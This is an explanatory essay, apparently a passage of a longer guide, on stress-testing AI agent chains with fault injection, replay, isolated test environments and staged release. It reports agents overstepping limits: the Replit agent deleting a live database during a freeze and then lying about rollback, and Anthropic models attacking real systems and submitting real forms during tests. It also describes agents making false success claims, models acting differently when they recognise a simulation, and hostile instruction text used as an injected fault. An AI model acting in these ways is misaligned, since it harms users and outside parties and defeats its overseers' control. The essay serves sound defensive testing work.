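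That percentage mixed two groups of patients that should have stayed separate. The user missed the mistake on review, and a clinical reviewer caught it days later. According to Thoughtworks, the organisation could check the user's intent, the query, its execution, the returned rows and the presentation, but not how the agent had matched the terms in the two systems.

A longer demonstration would probably not have exposed this problem. The missing rule was a permanent fault, so the agent could have answered the same question a hundred times and given a plausible percentage each time. Questions about other groups of patients would have helped only if someone had known the right answers. It would have been more useful to add a reviewer with clinical knowledge, or to compare the number of patients in the result with the number enrolled in Medicare Advantage. Thoughtworks recommends writing down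 the rule that nobody belongs to both plans and having software apply it whenever an agent combines the data.

The invoice chain could make the same kind of mistake if the contract archive lists a supplier's two subsidiaries separately but the accounting system lists them under one name. The contract check would compare the invoice with the wrong subsidiary's prices and approve it, and every run of the demonstration would look fine.

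### Nine days with Replit

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent deleted it during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

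The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback function that covered database changes. Vanlightly recounts in a blog post that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists invented test results and fake data.

Until the deletion, the project had been a fairly convincing demonstration. Lemkin had already complained of unauthorised changes and made-up data but still seemed positive about Replit at the end of the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware. Eight days without a deletion are weak evidence of safety. If each day carries the same independent risk, they are compatible with a chance of deletion of up to 31 per cent a day.

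A longer demonstration would have helped only partly here. An hour with the agent might have shown nothing wrong, but several days did reveal a warning sign. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces a post in which Lemkin describes the agent as "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion. An agent that ignores a freeze while editing a web page may also ignore one while it has access to a database. Even a longer trial might not have triggered the deletion. If it had, and the trial had used a copy of the data, the deletion would have done no harm.

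Observing an agent is a slow way to find out whether it can cause a rare disaster. It would take about 300 days without a deletion to show that the risk of one is below 1 per cent a day. Checking the permissions of Replit's agent on the first day would probably have shown, without running it, that it could delete live data. Replit's fixes after the incident included separating the databases, which limits what an agent can destroy whatever its failure rate.

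## Stress-testing a chain before release, and what a pass proves

Waiting for faults to occur on their own is a slow way to test a chain. If the supplier database returns an outdated record once in a thousand lookups, 300 ordinary test runs have a 74 per cent chance of never encountering one. Engineers therefore cause faults on purpose, a practice called fault injection, and observe how the system responds.

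### A test plan for the invoice chain

A team could plan the test as follows:

1. List every step and its side effects, here the payment and the notification.
2. Write down what must never happen, such as a payment to an account that isn't on file, a payment of the wrong amount or a second payment for one invoice.
3. Choose the faults for each step.
4. Fix the call at which each fault fires and whether it lasts for one call or the rest of the run.
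5. Repeat each combination of step and fault, because a model's output varies.
6. Process the same invoices without faults for comparison.
7. Check the final state of the accounting system and the accountant's mailbox as well as the agent's answer.

Seven kinds of fault cover most of the trouble described so far:

| Fault | Example | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The contract archive returns nothing, with status "ok" | 1 to 6 |
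| Truncated | The email arrives without the second page of the invoice | 1 to 6 |
| Stale | The supplier lookup returns last year's record | 1 to 4 |
| Wrong but plausible | The extracted amount is €1,340 instead of €1,840 | 1 to 6 |
| Error | The accounting system reports that it is unavailable | 1 to 6 |
| Timeout after the action | The payment goes out, but no confirmation arrives | 5 and 6 |
| Hostile text | A supplier record contains an instruction to use another account | 1 to 6 |

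The plan tests six faults at each of six steps and repeats each combination 20 times, which takes 6 × 6 × 20 = 720 runs. The repeats should use 20 different invoices from the company's own mail, including some credit notes, and the same 20 for every fault.

Faults can also be injected at random. Suresh Babu and Agrawal gave each step a set chance of a fault, so longer tasks met more of them. At 10 per cent per step, a six-step run has a 47 per cent chance of at least one fault and a ten-step run 65 per cent. They made the runs repeatable with seeds, starting numbers that make a random generator reproduce the same sequence. Random faults are useful for comparing two designs under general stress, but fixed faults are better for a release decision because every combination is run 20 times.

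### Results and a release rule

Suppose the 720 runs have these results, which are invented:

| Fault | Runs | Paid correctly | Stopped and alerted a person | Gave a false report | Made a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 120 | 71 | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Truncated | 120 | 64 | 47 | 7 | 2 |
| Stale | 80 | 38 | 33 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong but plausible | 120 | 52 | 51 | 6 | 11 |
| Error | 120 | 97 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
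| Timeout after the action | 40 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hostile text | 120 | 66 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 720 | 425 | 256 | 20 | 19 |

Stopping and alerting a person counts as a success here, because no chain can pay an invoice correctly if the contract is missing. The team should agree on a release rule before it sees any results, for example:

- A single wrong payment blocks the release.
- For each combination of step and fault, at least 19 of the 20 runs must end with a correct payment or a stop and an accurate alert.
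- Without faults, the chain must pay at least 95 per cent of the invoices correctly. Otherwise a chain that always stopped would pass.
- A run counts only if the log confirms that the fault fired.

This chain fails the rule, although 97 per cent of its runs ended without a wrong payment. The team should next look at individual combinations. If nine of the 11 wrong payments in the fourth row came from step 4, where the test substituted another supplier's price, the contract check needs fixing. The team should then repeat the whole plan, since a fix for one fault can make the chain worse at handling another.

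A clean pass would still leave a lot of uncertainty. By the bounds given earlier, 20 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent for that combination. How much this matters depends on how often the fault occurs in live use. If runs rarely contain two faults, the overall rate of wrong payments is roughly:

P(wrong payment) ≈ f₀q₀ + f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + …

Here f₀ is the share of live runs without a fault, and q₀ is the chance of a wrong payment in those runs. The other terms give the same two figures for runs with each fault. If outdated supplier records affect one run in 1,000, a q of 14 per cent adds 1.4 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices. If they affect one run in ten, it adds 140. The company can estimate q through fault injection, but it has to learn f from live operation.

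### Between the agent and its tools

Faults are easiest to inject between the agent and its tools, because neither has to change. Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector around faults from developers' reports. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments, determines whether to inject a fault, forwards the call and alters the reply if necessary, and records what it did. Similar code between the harness and the model provider can inject faults into step 2, which uses no tool.

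To test the payment timeout, the injector has to forward the request, let the accounting system pay, and then withhold the confirmation. If it withholds the request instead, no payment is made, and a chain that blindly retries will pass the test. MCP-Injector's timing faults act before the request goes out or in place of it, so a team testing payments would have to add a fault that withholds the confirmation after payment.

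### Recording and replaying tool responses

Tests with live tools are hard to repeat because the data changes. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls the tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the test supplies recorded responses. If a live rerun gives a different result, the cause may be the agent or new data. A replay rules out new data, but the test needs a rule for requests that aren't in the recording. *Firefly* (2026), a system for generating training data, uses a language model to adapt the recorded response when a request differs from a recorded one only in a minor detail, and returns an error when no recorded call fits.

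*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) combines replay with fault injection. The program first runs the agent with its real tools and saves every response. It then runs the agent again with the saved responses, changing exactly one of them. Any call the agent didn't make in the first run goes to the real tool. In a third run, the developer adds a possible fix and repeats the fault.

The researchers wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each of 12 types of fault, for a total of 120. The three groups of faults were errors and changed formats, bad data without an error, and hostile text. The agents passed this many scenarios:

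| Agent | Errors and changed formats (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Hostile text (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in either of two harnesses | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst on bad data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, marked with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current. Most of these models are old, so the totals are a better guide to which faults are hard than to what current agents can do.

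Mazumder and Lia then tried fixes on Llama. Automatic retries raised its passes on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten, but passes on stale data fell from four to three. Passes on denied permissions also rose from three to ten, which would be surprising in real use. The injected denial applied to only one call, so the second attempt succeeded, whereas an expired password would have failed again. A test plan therefore has to specify how long each fault lasts, or a fix can pass even though it wouldn't work outside the test.

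Combining all the fixes brought the pass rate on timeouts to only six in ten, so fixes can interfere with one another. Mazumder and Lia got identical outcomes when they repeated 36 scenarios. But Llama passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison and 72 when they ran the suite again without a fix, so a difference of a few scenarios between two agents means little.

### The same invoice in a different form

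Another kind of test changes the input in ways that shouldn't affect the result. A supplier might write the amount as 1.840,00 or 1,840.00, put the due date before the invoice number or add a paragraph about the holidays. In every case the accounting system should end up with the same payment. The team can compare the payments without knowing the right answer, but the comparison misses an error that occurs in every version.

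*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents this way on simulated scheduling, travel, customer-support and shopping tasks. Code checked the final state, such as whether a booking existed under the right name. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9 per cent on the original requests to 88.1 per cent on heavily altered ones. The heavier alterations included irrelevant details and mid-request corrections as well as rewording.

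The sample was small. Each percentage comes from 160 runs, made up of 20 tasks, two agent designs, two fault levels and two repeats, so the number of failures rose from five to 19. The drop is probably real for these tasks, but 20 tasks can't represent office work in general. Gupta's comparison of faults had just 80 runs for each type:

| Injected fault | Successful runs (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Timeouts | 79 |
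| Partial responses | 78 |
| A mixture | 77 |
| Rate limits | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the best and worst results differ by only four runs, which could easily be chance. The evidence also falls well short of supporting the advice to expect 70 to 80 per cent in production from an agent that scores 90 per cent on a benchmark.

### Faults that never fire

An injected fault has no effect if the agent doesn't make the call that triggers it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan injected some faults by making a particular tool unavailable or renaming one of its inputs. These faults fired in only 71 and 74 per cent of trials, even though Kraishan had chosen the tools from a known correct solution. Kraishan excluded every trial in which the planned fault did not fire, leaving 1,694 of 1,920.

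Counting trials in which the fault never fired as passes makes a chain look more reliable than it is. If a fault fires in 14 of 20 runs and the chain handles all 14, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent, but counting all 20 runs as passes would lower that limit to 14 per cent. Excluding the other six runs is better but imperfect, because it leaves only runs in which the agent chose the tool with the fault. For the invoice chain, the team should repeat each combination until the fault has fired in 20 runs, and report separately how often it didn't fire.

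Before collecting data, Kraishan also tested the injector and confirmed that each fault fired once and at the right point, that runs meant to be fault-free contained no faults, and that a corrupted reply left the underlying records unchanged.

Runs without faults are just as necessary, because without them a team might blame a fault for differences that would have occurred anyway. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. With a missing tool, agents matched a fault-free run clearly less often, in 39.9 per cent of trials, but the effects of timeouts, renamed inputs and corrupted values stayed within the normal variation between runs.

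### How closely a test system matches the real one

A test needs copies of the supplier database, the contract archive and the accounting system, and these copies can have faults. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of whether agents stay within their instructions, describes a test system with four faults. It returned empty results for queries it could not interpret, ignored misspelled field names, gave identical figures for every portfolio, and stored records in an order that kept agents from ever reaching some of them. All four faults looked like normal responses and changed what the agents did. The researchers threw out 51 runs and wrote a script with 15 checks of the test system.

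A simulated tool built only from documentation reproduces only documented behaviour. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personal apps, compared simulated tools with real ones in the same starting state. Tools simulated from documentation alone scored 53.3 per cent on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They often rejected valid requests because of rules that did not exist, and they returned generic errors instead of the real server's codes. Adding observations of the real tools' behaviour roughly tripled the similarity between simulated and real responses.

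*ClawEnvKit* (2026) automatically generates test environments with simulated services. It argues that a correct request to a simulated email service shows the same ability as one to the real service, because an agent uses the same skills whenever the addresses, inputs and response formats are the same. The simulated services also return errors for a quarter of calls. The paper acknowledges that they don't reproduce complicated logins or changes to real interfaces over time.

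That argument holds fairly well for measuring whether an agent can choose and call tools, but less well for measuring reliability, which often depends on undocumented behaviour. The people-search service described earlier, for example, ignored a filter written with a hyphen, whereas a simulation based on its documentation would probably have applied the filter or returned an error. The team should therefore build its copies from recorded responses of the real systems, including failed ones. Many software suppliers also offer an official test version, though it may have shorter queues and less data.

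### When the same failure has different causes

A team can misdiagnose a failure even when the injected fault works as planned. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that changes a customer's reservation. The injector blocks the change but lets the tool report success. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. In one run, it tells the customer that the change is complete and only then reads the unchanged reservation. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first and still makes the same false claim. A table of results would count both runs as the same failure.

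He and colleagues ran 1,191 tests with four kinds of injected fault and five models. They recorded when an agent first used the false information and when evidence against it first appeared in the context. In the main analysis of the blocked reservation change, agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs:

| When the contrary evidence appeared | Runs that relied on the false confirmation |
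|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the information | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Only 17 of the 101 failures are therefore evidence that an agent ignored a contradiction. In most of the others, the agent hadn't looked at the reservation, which was unchanged. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it and failed in all 30 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs and failed in one.

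The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the agent never reads the record, the harness can read it after every change. If the agent reads the record but ignores the result, code has to compare the record with the request and stop the run if they don't match. He et al. removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation again. Without it, no agent saw the evidence in time, and failures rose from 76 out of 115 to all 115.

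An agent's final statement also doesn't show whether it avoided an error. In 26 of the 27 runs in which the evidence came late, the agent was no longer defending the false claim at the end, but the customer had already received it. He and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether an agent avoided the error, whether it later changed its view and whether it repaired the effects.

Model judges have trouble with these distinctions. He and colleagues checked one automated method against human labels. It identified reliance on false information fairly well, with an F1 of 0.82, but it found the exact step where the reliance began in only 51 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 16 of 30 agents that had received false information without relying on it. Asking a simpler question helps. Kraishan's judge and a human coder agreed poorly on three categories of reaction, but they agreed in 85.9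 per cent of cases on whether the agent had treated a result as a problem. As with the monitor by Kaynar and colleagues, code should check whatever it can, including every payment.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

A test that deliberately provokes failures must not be able to pay real suppliers. Incidents at Anthropic in 2026 showed how the separation between tests and real systems can fail. The company tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. In these incidents, the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet available.

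According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

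The incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the first three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it had been able to reach had not detected the intrusions. The review missed a fourth incident, from January.

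Anthropic first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their environment was real. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation while trying to find money for a phone number it needed to register an email address. So telling a model that its environment is closed does not isolate the model, and can give it a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

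Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to do the following:

- Block internet access by default and verify the block before every evaluation.
- Keep the keys for the model's interface outside the test environment.
- State what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").
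- Have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because agents look for other routes when it isn't.
- Monitor runs as they happen and end any that leave the scope.

The point about solvable tasks matters for fault injection because fault injection makes tasks unsolvable on purpose. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a closely related case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*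 reports that Anthropic then cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

An invoice agent whose test accounting system is down might look for another one and find the live system. The test environment should contain no password or key that works on the live system, and its network should reach only test systems. A test mail server should keep every message instead of sending it. Before each batch of tests, a short script can try to reach the live accounting system and cancel the batch if it succeeds. Tools like *AgentCheck* need the same protection because they begin with a real run, which makes real tool calls.

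### From test runs to live payments

A chain that passes its tests can next do a shadow run, in which it processes real invoices without paying them. The chain does steps 1 to 4 and records the payment it would make, while the accountant works as usual. Software then compares the chain's payments with the accountant's. If the company has 200 invoices a day, and the chain gets 2 per cent wrong and the accountant 1 per cent, they will disagree on up to six a day. Someone has to check each disagreement against the original invoice, since the accountant may be the one who made the mistake.

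Shadow runs include the credit notes and odd scans that a test set may lack. They also show how often tools return empty or outdated data, which gives the company its first estimates of f. They don't test the payment step, because the chain never sends a payment or waits for a confirmation.

The first live payments should therefore be few, small and subject to approval. Suppose the chain mispays 2 per cent of invoices and the company takes a working week to discover it. By then, the chain would have made about 20 wrong payments if it handled all 200 invoices a day, but only about one if it handled 5 per cent of them. However, rare faults take longer to appear in a small release. At ten invoices a day, a fault that affects one invoice in 1,000 would take about 100 working days to appear. A company can increase the share in stages, as long as each stage lasts longer than it takes to discover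 a wrong payment.

Before the release, the company should also decide what will make it stop or roll back. A single payment to an account that isn't on file could stop all payments at once, while a rise in cases that go to a person might only halt the expansion. Rolling back to the previous version doesn't recover money already sent, and it can cause a duplicate payment. If the two versions build idempotency keys differently and a rollback interrupts a payment, the old version may send the same payment again under another key. Both versions should build keys in the same way, and the team should practise a rollback in the middle of a run before it needs one.

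Incident counts mean little without the number of runs. Pan and colleagues recommend tracking failures per unit of use before and after each repair. In two years of data on Waymo's self-driving test cars, they found a slight decline in how often the cars left autonomous mode per mile, but it was not distinguishable from zero after they allowed for large swings from month to month. Similarly, a fall from six wrong payments one month to three the next is weak evidence that a repair worked.

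### Turning an incident into a test

When something goes wrong in live use, the record of that run can become a permanent test. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records each of an agent's model calls, tool calls and choices of next step. The developer can later replay some of these from the record and run the others with new code.

One of the six example incidents involves an invoice payment in the wrong currency. The repair adds a currency check to the payment tool. If a test replays everything, including the tool's old reply, the new check never runs, and the test gives the same result with or without it. The test has to replay the model's original mistake but run the payment tool live. In all six incidents, this mixed replay failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code, while replaying everything failed both.

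Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing one comparison with another. The mixed replay detected 51, and replaying everything detected none. Of the 141 changes that the mixed replay missed, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, and 31 changed only details that the test ignored, such as a status label. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through.

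The 110 changes show how narrow such a test is. Suppose a payment of €18,400 led the company to add a limit of €5,000. If a programmer later changes the limit to €15,000 by mistake, the test still passes, because the tool still blocks €18,400. The team should also test payments just below and just above €5,000. The replay reuses the old model's output, so it can't show whether a new model would make the original mistake. Chawla and Koul used simulated models and wrote the incidents and tests together, so their results show that the method works as designed, but not how many real incidents it would catch.

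### What testing cannot settle in advance

A test can include only faults that someone has thought of or already seen. Anthropic had tested its models extensively before release, but never with an exercise that gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added such tests and expects that other gaps remain.

The number of fault combinations quickly becomes too large to test. The invoice plan has 36 single faults, which form 630 pairs, and testing each pair 20 times would take 12,600 runs. Mazumder and Lia also injected only one fault at a time, and they warn that a confirmed fix does not prove general reliability. A team can still test the pairs of faults most likely to occur together, such as a slow accounting system and a harness restart. No list of faults can cover attackers who adapt to the chain's checks.

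A model may also behave differently in a test than in live use. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tested newer models in it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems. An invoice agent might treat a supplier called "Test GmbH" with more or less care than a real one.

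Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues note that evidence applies to one exact configuration, and that a change to the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow may invalidate it. If the provider replaces the model in May, a pass from March no longer covers the chain that is paying invoices. At three minutes a run and ten runs at a time, the 720-run plan takes about three and a half hours, so the company can repeat it overnight after each change.
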